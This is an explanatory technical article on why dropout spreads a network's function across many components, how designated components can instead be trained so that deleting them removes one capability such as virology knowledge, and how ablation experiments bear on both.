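# Tolerating the deletion of network components versus confining a capability to them

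## What is the difference between surviving a deletion and losing one capability by it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, the network makes predictions on many examples. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error (the gradient), then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody assigns skills to particular weights, so a language model, which predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, may well use many of the same weights for Spanish grammar and the biology of viruses.

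Engineers can influence this arrangement for two different purposes. Some want a *removal-robust* network, which hardly changes when it loses any one of its parts. Others want a *removal-selective* part, whose deletion removes one chosen capability from the network and little else. The two can look alike on ordinary tests after a deletion, so the definitions have to be exact.

### Components, ablation and loss

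A component is any part of a network that one can switch off as a unit. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of neurons that processes each position separately. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count whole attention layers, single heads, MLP layers and single neurons as components because each adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum from which the model finally computes its prediction. A module that engineers add to the standard design is a component too.

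Because the contributions are added together, it is easy to delete, or ablate, one by replacing it with zero and summing the rest. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ablate attention heads and MLP neurons by setting their weights to zero after training. Researchers who only want to learn what a component does often substitute its average output (mean ablation) or its output on unrelated text (resample ablation), since a zero can disturb later layers in ways that have little to do with the component's function. For removal, zero is the relevant choice because the weights have to be gone.

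Loss measures how badly the network predicts. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over text the model did not see in training. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in ten for the right token, and a loss of 3.0 to about one in twenty. Everything below depends on computing the loss separately for each kind of text.

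### Dropout, and why anyone wants robustness

Dropout also switches components off, but randomly, briefly, and during training. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) omitted each hidden neuron with probability 0.5 each time they presented a training example. They wanted to prevent co-adaptation, in which a neuron is useful only alongside several specific others, so that deleting one disrupts the rest.

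Let q be the probability of keeping a unit and y its output. During training, the next layer receives r·y, where r is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. At test time every unit is kept, so the next layer would receive more on average than it did in training. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues correct for this in *Dropout* (2014) by multiplying the unit's outgoing weights by q. If a unit's output is 4 and q = 0.5, it delivers 4 half the time and 0 the other half during training, which averages 2. With the correction, it always delivers 2 at test time. Standard software now makes this correction during training instead, by dividing the surviving outputs by q.

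Structured dropout tosses one coin for a whole group of weights, such as a head, a channel or a layer. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, apply it to entire transformer layers under the name LayerDrop. In the version that Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, recommend, a layer that computes f(h) from its input h produces, during training,

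h + (m/q) · f(h), with m = 1 with probability q and m = 0 otherwise.

When m is 0, the input passes through unchanged and the computer can skip the layer's calculations. At test time the layer outputs h + f(h), which is exactly the average of its outputs in training.

*Uniform* dropout deletes every component with the same probability, whatever the training example is about. A unit is as likely to be missing on a sentence about viruses as on a recipe. This encourages the network to develop redundancy, with every function available from more than one place.

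Such a network is attractive in practice because it can be cut down. Fan and colleagues extract shallower models from one large trained model with no further training. Developers of large language models have mostly given up dropout, but Elhoushi and colleagues argue for bringing back layer dropout. In their experiments it saved up to 25 percent of the training computation, and the resulting models tolerated skipped layers well enough to run up to 1.5 times faster. Fault tolerance is another motive. Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, put each neuron of a very small network on its own cheap microcomputer and trained with dropout so that the network would keep its accuracy when some of the computers failed. They give a theoretical argument that the limit is 15 percent of the neurons.

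### Retain data, forget data and the filtered model

People who want a removal-selective component have a different problem, which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call the dual-use dilemma in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, so a developer with a single model for all customers must either give everyone the dangerous knowledge or deny everyone the useful knowledge. If virology sat in a removable component, the developer could keep it for a vetted laboratory and remove it for the public. (The paper informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task.) Developers may also want to be able to remove private information and memorized passages.

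*Forget data* are data for the capability that deletion should remove, and *retain data* are data on which the model should still perform well. The natural standard of success is a *filtered model*, which developers train from scratch without the forget data. It never had the capability, so there is nothing to recover. However, filtering requires a separate training run for every combination of capabilities, which is the main reason for trying deletion instead.

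To make deletion work, developers usually pick *designated components* before training starts. In an experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. Developers then need a *data-dependent mask*, a rule that determines from an example's label or identity which components are active, or receive updates, on that example. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), each training sequence runs through a set of shared neurons plus a few memorization neurons assigned to that sequence. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) leaves the forward computation unchanged and blocks or reweights gradients by data type, so that chosen data update only chosen components. It also reports *absorption*, in which the network tends to learn unlabelled forget data in the designated components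 once labelled forget data have specialised them.

Uniform dropout masks components at random, so it doesn't associate any component with a particular subject, but a mask that depends on the data can.

### The two properties as formulas

Write N for the trained network, N∖S for the same network after the ablation of component S, and L(N, D) for the loss of N on data of kind D. The network is removal-robust with respect to S if, for *every* kind of data D,

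−ε ≤ L(N∖S, D) − L(N, D) ≤ ε,

where ε is some small tolerance. A network that deserves the name without qualification meets this for each of its components, deleted one at a time. Deleting several together is a harder test, and passing the easier one does not guarantee it.

For removal-selectivity, let R be the retain data, F the forget data and N′ the filtered model. Component S is removal-selective if it meets two conditions:

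Retain condition: L(N∖S, R) − L(N, R) ≤ ε

Forget condition: L(N′, F) − δ ≤ L(N∖S, F) ≤ L(N′, F) + δ

with δ another small tolerance. The forget condition has an upper limit as well as a lower one, which may seem odd if the aim is to forget. But a model that has never read a virology paper still knows English, and it will predict a good many of the words in one. If the loss on virology climbs far above the filtered model's, the ablation has probably broken something besides virology.

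The retain condition is robustness again, with the words "every kind of data" cut down to retain data. A clean removal thus requires that the network tolerate the loss of S on R and depend on S for F. Full robustness rules out the dependence. If N is robust to the loss of S on the forget data, then L(N∖S, F) is at most L(N, F) + ε, while the forget condition puts it at L(N′, F) − δ or higher. Both can hold only if

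L(N′, F) − L(N, F) ≤ ε + δ,

that is, only if training on the forget data taught the network next to nothing that it would not have picked up anyway. For any capability worth removing, one and the same component cannot satisfy both definitions.

The retain condition needs a qualification, because even a perfect removal worsens performance on retain data that lie close to the forget data. When Shilov and colleagues filtered biology articles out of a Wikipedia training set, the loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment rose as well. For neighbouring subjects, the fair comparison is again the model trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues warn that where a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a desired one, no method may be able to separate them.

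### Four outcomes of one deletion

Deleting S can leave retain performance intact or not, and forget performance intact or not. The losses in this table are invented for illustration.

| Model | Retain loss | Forget loss | Retain performance | Forget performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2.50 | 2.60 | – | – |
| Filtered model | 2.50 | 3.40 | – | – |
| After deletion: spare part | 2.52 | 2.62 | kept | kept |
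| After deletion: clean removal | 2.52 | 3.40 | kept | lost |
| After deletion: general damage | 4.40 | 4.50 | lost | lost |
| After deletion: damage without removal | 3.60 | 2.65 | lost | kept |

S is a *spare part* if the network can do without it on all data, which is the result uniform dropout ought to produce. Either S did little or other components supply the same function. Sometimes they do so without further training, which researchers call self-repair. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head directly adds 0.5 to the model's score for the correct token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2 because the rest of the network makes up the other 0.3. Self-repair doesn't require dropout, since McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed it in language models trained without dropout. It also makes this row harder to interpret. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*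 (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that self-repair can make an ablation understate how much a component contributed, so "spare" describes what happens after the deletion, not what S was doing before it.

Removal-selectivity describes the *clean removal* row. *LoKiFormer* (2026) reports a roughly similar result for a language model whose memory consists of separate "knowledge fields". Zeroing one field cut performance on algebra questions by 31.8 percent and did less harm in the other four subjects tested. This shows selectivity, but only a comparison with a filtered model could show whether the removal was complete.

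*General damage* is easy to mistake for successful forgetting if one looks only at the forget loss. Cloud and colleagues routed twenty virology-related tokens to a small block of neurons in a model with 0.7 billion weights, then deleted the block. Loss rose by 1.687 on virology-related text, but it rose even more on general web text, by 1.939. The selectivity became visible only after repair. They fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general text, then retrained it on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge would come back. After this, loss was still higher by 0.182 on virology and 0.032 on the web text.

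*Damage without removal* means S was the wrong component. Deleting an attention head that serves only English would fall in this row if the aim were to remove Spanish.

The usual check after an ablation is whether general performance survives. This rules out general damage and damage without removal, but it tests only the retain condition, which a spare part meets as well as a selective component does. In the table, both have a retain loss of 2.52.

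Averaging the loss over the whole test set does not help much either. Suppose forget data make up 1 percent of a mixed test set, about the share that Roland and colleagues used for their four specialised subjects together. With the invented losses above, deleting the spare part raises the average loss by 0.020 and the clean removal raises it by 0.028. That difference of 0.008 is easy to overlook, although the gap on the forget data is 0.78, so the forget data need to be measured separately. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) applies the same two-sided demand to single facts. Removing a set of weights must hurt the model on the target fact in the target task, without affecting other facts or the same fact in other tasks.

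An ablated model whose forget loss matches the filtered model's may still have the internal machinery for the task. Cloud and colleagues distinguish lacking that machinery from merely performing badly, and a single loss figure cannot separate the two. Researchers therefore use a *relearning test*, in which they fine-tune the ablated model on some forget data and see how quickly the capability returns. Shilov and colleagues count the training steps until the forget loss returns to the level of a model trained on all the data. Roland and colleagues instead fix the amount of forget data, at 512 text sequences in their larger experiments, and record the lowest loss the model reaches. If the capability was only suppressed, it comes back much faster than a filtered model can learn it.

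## Why does uniform dropout spread function over many components?

Engineers were making hidden units fail at random during training some twenty years before anyone called it dropout. They wanted hardware that would keep working after a part broke. *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* points out that neural networks do not automatically tolerate the loss of a unit. The paper applied a remedy that Carlo Séquin and Reed Clay had proposed in 1990, injecting faults during training, and found that intermittent, randomly selected faults could improve fault tolerance dramatically.

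Judd and Munro, in *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, studied what such training changes inside a network. Their networks had eight inputs, thirty hidden units and eight outputs, and the task was to switch on the output that matched the one active input. During training, hidden units randomly misfired by flipping the sign of their output. Networks trained with more misfiring were more robust to it afterwards.

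Judd and Munro found that as the fault rate in training rose, the patterns of hidden activity for different inputs moved further apart, as they do in error-correcting codes for noisy telephone lines. Function spread over many units because this separation protects against errors. If the patterns for two inputs differ in only two units, one misfire can make them impossible to tell apart, but if they differ in ten, a pattern with several errors is still closer to the right one. In one variant, six hidden units had to distinguish four inputs while at most one unit in each group of three misfired. The network learned to store two yes-or-no facts, each in three copies, so that a majority vote could correct the error.

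### Dropout and co-adaptation

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits chance patterns in its training data and then does worse on new data. They blamed much of this on co-adaptation. In ordinary training, the gradient for each unit depends on what all the others are doing, so one unit may end up correcting another's mistakes. If dropout removes the other unit half the time, that correction is useless or harmful half the time, so training favours features that help alongside many different combinations of units.

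Srivastava and colleagues compare the effect of dropout to splitting up a large conspiracy, since ten conspiracies of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly. They also trained two small networks to reconstruct images of handwritten digits, one with dropout and one without. Both reconstructed new images about equally well, but single units responded to edges, strokes and spots in the network trained with dropout and did not seem to detect anything meaningful in the other.

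Dropout can spread a function over many units without making them copies of one another. Srivastava and colleagues argue that plain copying is a poor defence against dropout, just as repeating a message is a poor way to protect it from noise. A good code gives more protection with the same number of symbols. They expect units in a layer to keep learning different things. Redundancy can therefore consist of overlapping contributions, with no single unit serving as a spare.

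### A toy model

The following model is only an illustration, but it is small enough to solve by hand. K units each pass on one signal, whose value is 1. Unit i multiplies the signal by a weight w_i, the network adds up the results, and the right answer is 1. During training, unit i survives with probability q_i, independently of the others, and the network divides the output of each survivor by q_i. With r_i = 1 if the unit survives and 0 if it does not, the prediction is

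ŷ = Σ (r_i / q_i) · w_i.

Each factor r_i/q_i averages 1, so the prediction averages S, the sum of the weights. The variance of the factor is (1 − q_i)/q_i, which we can call c_i. Expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction, and independent variances add, so

expected loss = (1 − S)² + Σ c_i w_i².

The first term depends only on the total weight, while the second is a penalty that dropout adds. To find the minimum, set the derivative for each weight to zero, which gives c_i w_i = 1 − S, or w_i = (1 − S)/c_i. Summing over all units, with A for the sum of the 1/c_j, gives S = (1 − S)A. Hence 1 − S = 1/(1 + A), and

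w_i = (1/c_i) / (1 + A).

Since 1/c_i equals q_i/(1 − q_i), each unit's share of the weight is proportional to its odds of surviving, so a designer can concentrate the weight by setting unequal drop rates.

Uniform dropout gives every unit the same odds and therefore the same share. With four units and q = 0.5, every c_i is 1, A is 4, and each weight is 1/5 = 0.2. The weights add up to 0.8, so the intact network has a loss of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Deleting one unit lowers the sum to 0.6 and raises the loss to 0.16. The table compares this solution with some alternatives.

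| Weights of the four units | Expected loss in dropout training | Loss intact | Loss without the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.25 each | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.2 each (the optimum) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Without dropout, only the intact loss matters. The first and third rows are equally good, as is any set of weights that adds up to 1, so the training objective doesn't penalize putting everything in one unit. With dropout, that arrangement has the worst training loss in the table, because the output is 2 when the unit survives (the network doubles it) and 0 when it doesn't, and both are off by 1.

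Gradient descent moves the weights from the first row to the last. The penalty shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so the weight of the unit that carries everything shrinks first. This creates a shortfall, 1 − S, which pushes all four weights up equally. The weights settle at equal values.

With dropout, the toy model's optimal output falls a little short of the right answer because smaller weights make the output vary less when units are dropped. This shortfall shrinks as the number of units grows. For K units with q = 0.5, each weight is 1/(K + 1), and the loss is 1/(K + 1)² intact and 4/(K + 1)² after one deletion. With 99 units, the losses are 0.0001 and 0.0004. Dropping units less often also reduces the shortfall. With four units and q = 0.8, each weight is about 0.235, and the loss is 0.003 intact and 0.087 after a deletion. The units have equal weights at any drop rate.

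### How far the result generalises

The penalty in the toy model is a special case of an older result. Srivastava and colleagues derived it for linear regression, where dropping inputs at random amounts to a penalty on squared weights with the same factor, (1 − q)/q. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) extended it to linear networks with one hidden layer and many inputs and outputs. In these networks, dropout adds a penalty for each hidden unit, equal to (1 − q)/q times the squared product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors.

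Terms with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. Mianjy and colleagues prove that any linear network can be rewritten to make these terms equal without changing what it computes, so every best solution under dropout has equal terms. In the special case where the incoming and outgoing weights are the same, they show that this also holds for every local minimum, however small the drop rate. In their simulations with 20 or 80 hidden units, the differences between units shrank towards zero, and they shrank faster with more dropout.

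Units can carry equal weight without being redundant. Suppose a linear network has two hidden units and has to pass on two unrelated signals of equal strength. It can satisfy the theorem by giving each unit one signal, but then deleting either unit destroys a signal completely. Spreading function requires more units than signals. Dropout helps with this, since Mianjy and colleagues also show that it shrinks all the independent parts of the network's mapping and removes the weakest, which leaves more units available for each remaining part.

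Real networks are nonlinear, and for them there is only an approximation. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *UniDrop*, expand the loss around the network's ordinary output. To second order, unit dropout adds

½ · (1 − q)/q · Σ (curvature of the loss in unit j) · (output of unit j)².

The curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the unit's output changes. In the toy model it is 2w_j², which gives back the penalty c_j w_j². Under this formula, dropout penalizes any single unit for having a large output to which the loss is very sensitive. But the expansion assumes small disturbances, and deleting a unit, let alone a whole layer, is not a small disturbance. The formula therefore suggests that function will spread but doesn't prove it.

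Structured dropout, which drops units in groups, spreads function across those groups but does not constrain how it is distributed within each one. Suppose the four units in the toy model form two pairs, and each pair is kept or dropped as a whole. The penalty then depends on each pair's total weight, not on how that weight is divided. At q = 0.5, each pair has a total weight of 1/3, but one unit may have all of it and the other none. A network trained by dropping whole layers can therefore be expected to tolerate the removal of a layer, but there is less reason to expect it to tolerate the removal of an arbitrary neuron.

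### LayerDrop

Transformers resemble the toy model in that their layers add contributions to the residual stream. Unlike in the toy model, later layers also take earlier layers' contributions as input, so a missing layer changes the input to everything after it.

Fan and colleagues used a LayerDrop rate of 0.2 in nearly all their experiments. If a network will be pruned from N layers to r, a drop rate of 1 − r/N makes it average r layers during training. For cutting a model in half, that rate is 0.5. In practice, networks tolerated more pruning than this formula suggests, and Fan and colleagues recommend 0.5 only for very small final models. According to Elhoushi and colleagues, the published code does not rescale the surviving layers. In the toy model, that would change the size of the weights but not the equal split.

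Fan and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which layers to delete after training: removing every other layer, searching for the best combination on validation data, and learning a separate drop rate for each layer. The last two were only marginally better than the first, so the researchers mostly removed every other layer.

Their language model had 16 layers and 247 million weights, and they trained it on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. The full model had a perplexity of 18.3 with LayerDrop and 18.7 without it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. After they cut the LayerDrop model to eight layers, its perplexity on validation text was 20.78. Further training lowered that only to 20.56, which suggests that the remaining layers had already learned to work without the others. A standard model did poorly when they pruned it the same way. The pruned LayerDrop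 models also beat small models trained from scratch at the reduced depth.

The advantage of pruned models over small models trained from scratch was less consistent for RoBERTa, a 12-layer language-understanding model that was cut to six or three layers and then fine-tuned on each task. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the pruned six-layer model scored 82.9 percent and the six-layer model trained from scratch scored 82.3. At three layers, the scores were 78.6 and 78.1. But on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, the pruned three-layer model scored 75.1, against 79.4 for the one trained from scratch.

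LayerDrop also did not make the layers interchangeable. When Fan and colleagues removed random sets of eight layers from the language model, losing the layers nearest the input and output did the most harm. Removing the whole first half or the whole second half was especially harmful. The toy model does not have this effect because its units have no order. Even with a uniform drop rate, something in a transformer has to turn raw tokens into a form that the middle layers can use.

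### Scheduled DropHead

Attention heads work in parallel within a layer, so they resemble the units of the toy model more closely. In ordinary training, a few heads come to contribute most to the model's performance. *Scheduled DropHead* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) reports, citing earlier measurements by Michel, Levy and Neubig, that this happens very early. One plausible reason is that a head has both incoming and outgoing weights, and the gradient on one set is proportional to the size of the other. A head with a small lead therefore learns faster, and once it has removed most of the error, the other heads receive little gradient.

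DropHead interrupts this by deleting whole heads at random during training. When the leading head is missing, the error returns and the surviving heads receive the gradient. The network then multiplies the output by the total number of heads divided by the number that survived. In the toy model, rescaling this way instead of dividing by q means that four equal weights of 0.25 give exactly the right answer unless all four units are missing. The survivors always average 0.25 and the rescaling multiplies that average by four, so equal sharing no longer reduces intact performance.

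The drop rate follows a V-shaped schedule. It starts high to stop a few heads from dominating, then falls to zero over the warm-up period at the start of training. After that, it slowly rises back to its starting value to limit overfitting later on. Zhou and colleagues set this value to 0.2 for translation.

They trained a standard large translation model with 16 heads per layer, and a version with 32 smaller heads and no more weights in total, on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. To test for dominance, they masked one head at a time, found the head in each layer whose masking did the most damage, and averaged the resulting changes in BLEU over the layers. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human reference translations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

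| Model | BLEU intact | Most important encoder head removed | Most important encoder–decoder head removed | Most important decoder head removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 heads, no DropHead | 28.7 | −0.47 | −1.05 | −0.32 |
| 16 heads, constant DropHead | 29.2 | −0.31 | −0.79 | −0.27 |
| 16 heads, Scheduled DropHead | 29.4 | −0.28 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 32 heads, no DropHead | 28.4 | −0.41 | −0.92 | −0.29 |
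| 32 heads, Scheduled DropHead | 29.6 | −0.21 | −0.54 | −0.20 |

Encoder heads read the English sentence, decoder heads read the German translation so far, and encoder–decoder heads connect the two. With 16 heads, Scheduled DropHead reduced the harm from losing the most important head by 22 to 40 percent. This spread function only partly across the heads. Some still matter more than others, and the model still loses 0.70 BLEU without its most important encoder–decoder head. With 32 heads, the reduction was larger, at 31 to 49 percent, which is consistent with the toy model, where adding units makes each one less important.

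Zhou and colleagues also pruned more and more of the heads, starting with the least important. BLEU fell more slowly in models trained with DropHead, and more slowly still with the schedule. When they applied DropHead only while fine-tuning BERT, an already trained language model, accuracy improved less than in a model trained from scratch. They suspect this is because the dominant heads had already formed before fine-tuning.

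### Language models since then

LayerDrop and DropHead were developed when models were trained on modest datasets many times over. Large language models are usually trained on each piece of text only once, which leaves little room for overfitting and makes the original argument for dropout much weaker. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained models of up to 1.4 billion weights with a single pass over the data. They found that ordinary dropout made the models worse at predicting text and at tests of grammar and reading comprehension. Using dropout only for the first 35 percent of training did not help either.

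Their proposed explanation is that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, so editing one leaves the others untouched. To test this, they tried to change facts in models trained with and without dropout. MEND, which edits weights, succeeded more often in the model without dropout, while ReFT, which edits internal representations, did about equally well in both. This is indirect support at best, because they did not locate or count the copies, and other differences between the models could also make one easier to edit.

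Dropping whole layers has worked better. Elhoushi and colleagues ran more than 2,400 training experiments in 2026, on models with 271 million to 8.2 billion weights. A constant, uniform layer drop rate of 0.2 raised the validation loss by 3.3 percent in the smallest model and by 2.8 percent in one with 906 million weights. The best results came from a rate that increased with depth and fell to zero over training. With this schedule, the 906-million-weight model used 5 percent less computation and reached a loss of 1.951, compared with 1.953 without dropout.

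A network trained with layer dropout apparently keeps some or all of its tolerance of missing layers even if the dropout stops before training ends. When Elhoushi and colleagues cut off the last layers of such models, they still did much better than ordinary ones, and about as well as models with a constant drop rate and the same saving in computation. In an ordinary model, leaving out even the last layer raised the loss considerably.

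They also found that dropping a layer's attention and MLP together raised the loss less than dropping each independently. They don't settle why, but mention evidence that the two work together. If that is right, the result matches the pairs in the toy model, where parts that are always dropped together can depend on each other without penalty.

One way to speed up text generation is to have a subset of the layers draft the next few tokens and the full model check them, which also shows how much the subset can do. For a 906-million-parameter model trained without dropout, the best subset that Elhoushi and colleagues found took 66 percent of the full model's running time, and the full model accepted 94 percent of its tokens. For the same model trained with a drop rate that rose to 0.4 in the last layer, the best subset took 48 percent of the time, and the full model accepted 97 percent of its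 tokens. The overall speed-up rose from 1.06 to 1.40 times.

### Redundancy for unwanted capabilities

Suppose the signal in the toy model is knowledge of virology that a developer wants to be able to delete. After uniform dropout, four units share it, so deleting one leaves most of the capability in place. The loss rises only to 0.16, whereas a network that had never learned any virology would output 0 and have a loss of 1.

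An experiment by Judd and Munro suggests that the spread of function under uniform dropout is related to which inputs the faults occur on. They trained small networks on four inputs and let the hidden units misfire only when one of those inputs was present. Even when all four inputs were equally common, the hidden pattern for that input moved further from the other three patterns than those three were from one another. The input on which units had failed therefore got the extra protection. Under uniform dropout, components fail on every input, so training rewards a network for doing each task in its data without any given component, whether or not anyone wants the task done.

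## Do ablation experiments confirm that dropout scatters function?

The most direct check is to train the same network with and without dropout, delete its units one at a time, and compare the damage. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) did this for an image classifier in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They found that dropout scattered function in the layer where they added it, but function became more concentrated in the layer below. Other researchers have found that dropout makes networks more modular, which sounds like the opposite of scattering. Differences in what each experiment deletes or counts explain much of this conflict, but not all of it.

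### One channel at a time

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which responds to one visual pattern anywhere in the image. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet on Places, a collection of 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They ablated one channel at a time by setting its weights to zero, then measured accuracy on 200 held-out photographs of each kind.

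Deleting any one channel lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. For example, deleting a fifth-layer channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so even a 50-point loss in one class lowers it by only about 0.14 points.

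For each channel, the researchers recorded the largest drop in accuracy that deleting it caused in any one class. They plotted these drops as a curve, sorted from largest to smallest. A low, flat curve would mean that no class depends much on any one channel. In the fifth layer of the original network, the curve starts at 50 points, and more than half of the channels, when deleted, lower some class's accuracy by more than 10 points.

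The original network already used dropout in two fully connected layers. They then trained a version that was identical except that it also dropped a random half of the fifth layer's channels in each training batch. The curve became much flatter, with smaller accuracy drops for all the channels. Far fewer channels responded to a recognisable concept such as a bed, and the network's accuracy was 2 percent lower. Based on the toy model, one would expect this scattering.

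The largest drops in class accuracy grew in the fourth layer, where Zhou and colleagues had not added dropout. They call this compensation but don't explain how it arises. One plausible reason is that dropout in the fifth layer only discourages reliance on single channels in that layer. If ten of them come to share the detection of beds, all ten may still take their input from the same fourth-layer channel. Deleting that channel would disable all ten, so a network can tolerate deletions in one layer and still be fragile in the layer below.

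The measure is somewhat noisy. With 200 photographs per class, a single photograph counts for half a percentage point, and the largest of 365 noisy drops will usually be above zero even for a useless channel. But the noise affects both versions, so it is unlikely to explain the flattening. Batch normalisation, a common technique that keeps each unit's outputs in a standard range during training, also flattened the curves, so dropout is evidently not the only thing that scatters function.

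### Deleting more than the trained share

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, suspected that dropout protects a network against the loss of units only up to the drop rate used in training. They argued that a network can guard against dropout by copying information to several units, but that training encourages only as many copies as that drop rate requires.

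Suppose a network trained with a drop rate of 0.1 stores a copy of a fact in each of two units. Dropout removes both in only 1 percent of training steps, so a third copy would add little. If someone later deletes a random half of the units, there is a 25 percent chance of losing both copies.

Morcos and colleagues tested dropout at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on small networks with two hidden layers that classified MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Some networks learned the true labels and others learned randomly shuffled ones, which a network can only memorise. The researchers then deleted units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. They deleted each unit by setting its output to zero, after finding that substituting the unit's average output did more damage.

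Every network kept nearly all its accuracy up to the trained drop rate. Beyond that rate, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon began to fail, as the copying argument predicts, while those trained on true labels kept much more of their accuracy. The suspected limit therefore exists for memorised labels but did not appear when there was a general pattern to learn.

Dropout probably didn't cause that extra tolerance, because the networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three drop rates. Morcos and colleagues suggest instead that a general rule takes up less of a network's capacity than a list of arbitrary answers, so a random deletion is less likely to hit something the network needs. This may also explain why LayerDrop models tolerated more pruning than expected from their drop rate.

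Larger image networks also have redundancy that does not seem to depend on dropout. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) describes redundancy spread across the neurons of networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and reports the same trends regardless of dropout strength. Removing neurons at random still reduced accuracy much more for a few classes than for the rest. A network trained without dropout is therefore a poor proxy for one that confines each function to a single place.

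### What the redundancy consists of

In small networks, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found units that behaved much like copies of each other, although Srivastava and colleagues had expected dropout to produce something more sophisticated. Lange and colleagues analysed 249 networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, again trained on MNIST. Some used dropout at rates from 0.05 to 0.7, and others used penalties on large weights. They measured the similarity of every pair of units in a layer in several ways, such as how closely the two outputs rose and fell together across test images.

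As the drop rate increased, the units separated into more clearly distinct groups, but the number of groups hardly changed. Lange and colleagues conclude that units within a group had become near-copies, perhaps so that when one is missing another can supply similar information. They inferred this from the units' similarity and did not test it by deleting units. The effect was also clearer in how units respond to inputs than in how they affect the output, and two units that respond alike can have different effects later in the network.

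*RED* (2021), which describes a compression method that merges redundant neurons, gives some support based on a network's weights. Applying dropout to the last layer of ResNet-56, an image classifier, allowed the merging step to remove more of the network's weights on average, although the amount varied a lot over ten runs.

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured redundancy with information theory and deleted neurons. In their terms, information is redundant if either of two neurons provides it alone, and synergistic if it can only be obtained from both together. They trained networks with ten neurons in each of two hidden layers on two simple tasks. In COPY, the network must output the first of two inputs. In XOR, it must output 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match, so neither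 input alone gives any information about the answer.

Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both the COPY and XOR tasks. Proca and colleagues then deleted neurons, starting with the most synergistic. COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until they had lost more than half of their neurons, but XOR networks still degraded quickly. The XOR networks did much better when the least synergistic neurons were deleted first. A function that depends on combining information may therefore remain sensitive to particular deletions even with dropout.

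*Shannon observables* (2025) reports that redundancy rose sharply in digit classifiers without dropout during their first pass through the training data. The data and the task thus produce some redundancy even without dropout. In these classifiers, some with layers of only five neurons, dropout made a layer less fragile, as measured by its "degree of vulnerability".

Redundancy takes up room. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, estimate how much information gets through a network if every layer loses a share D of its neurons. Let C be the capacity without any losses and N the number of layers with dropout. A code with no redundancy loses a further share D at each layer, which leaves about

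C(1 − D)^N,

whereas a redundant code can correct errors along the way and keep about C(1 − D). With half the neurons missing in each of three layers, that is 12.5 percent of the capacity against 50 percent. Redundancy is well worth having under dropout, but the network still carries less than it could have without dropout.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, looked for this loss of room in trained networks. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. To count features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. If p_i is entry i's share of the total activity, the number of *effective features* is

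F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one accounts for 70 percent of the activity and the other three for 10 percent each, F is about 2.6.

The networks had 16 to 128 hidden neurons, and each of their tasks was to determine whether a group of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50 percent. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature occupied several neurons, leaving room for fewer features, so the networks lost the less essential ones. Narrow networks had the sharpest declines, which is consistent with this explanation. But accuracy also fell with more dropout, so part of the decline may have occurred because the networks had learned less. The researchers describe the finding as exploratory.

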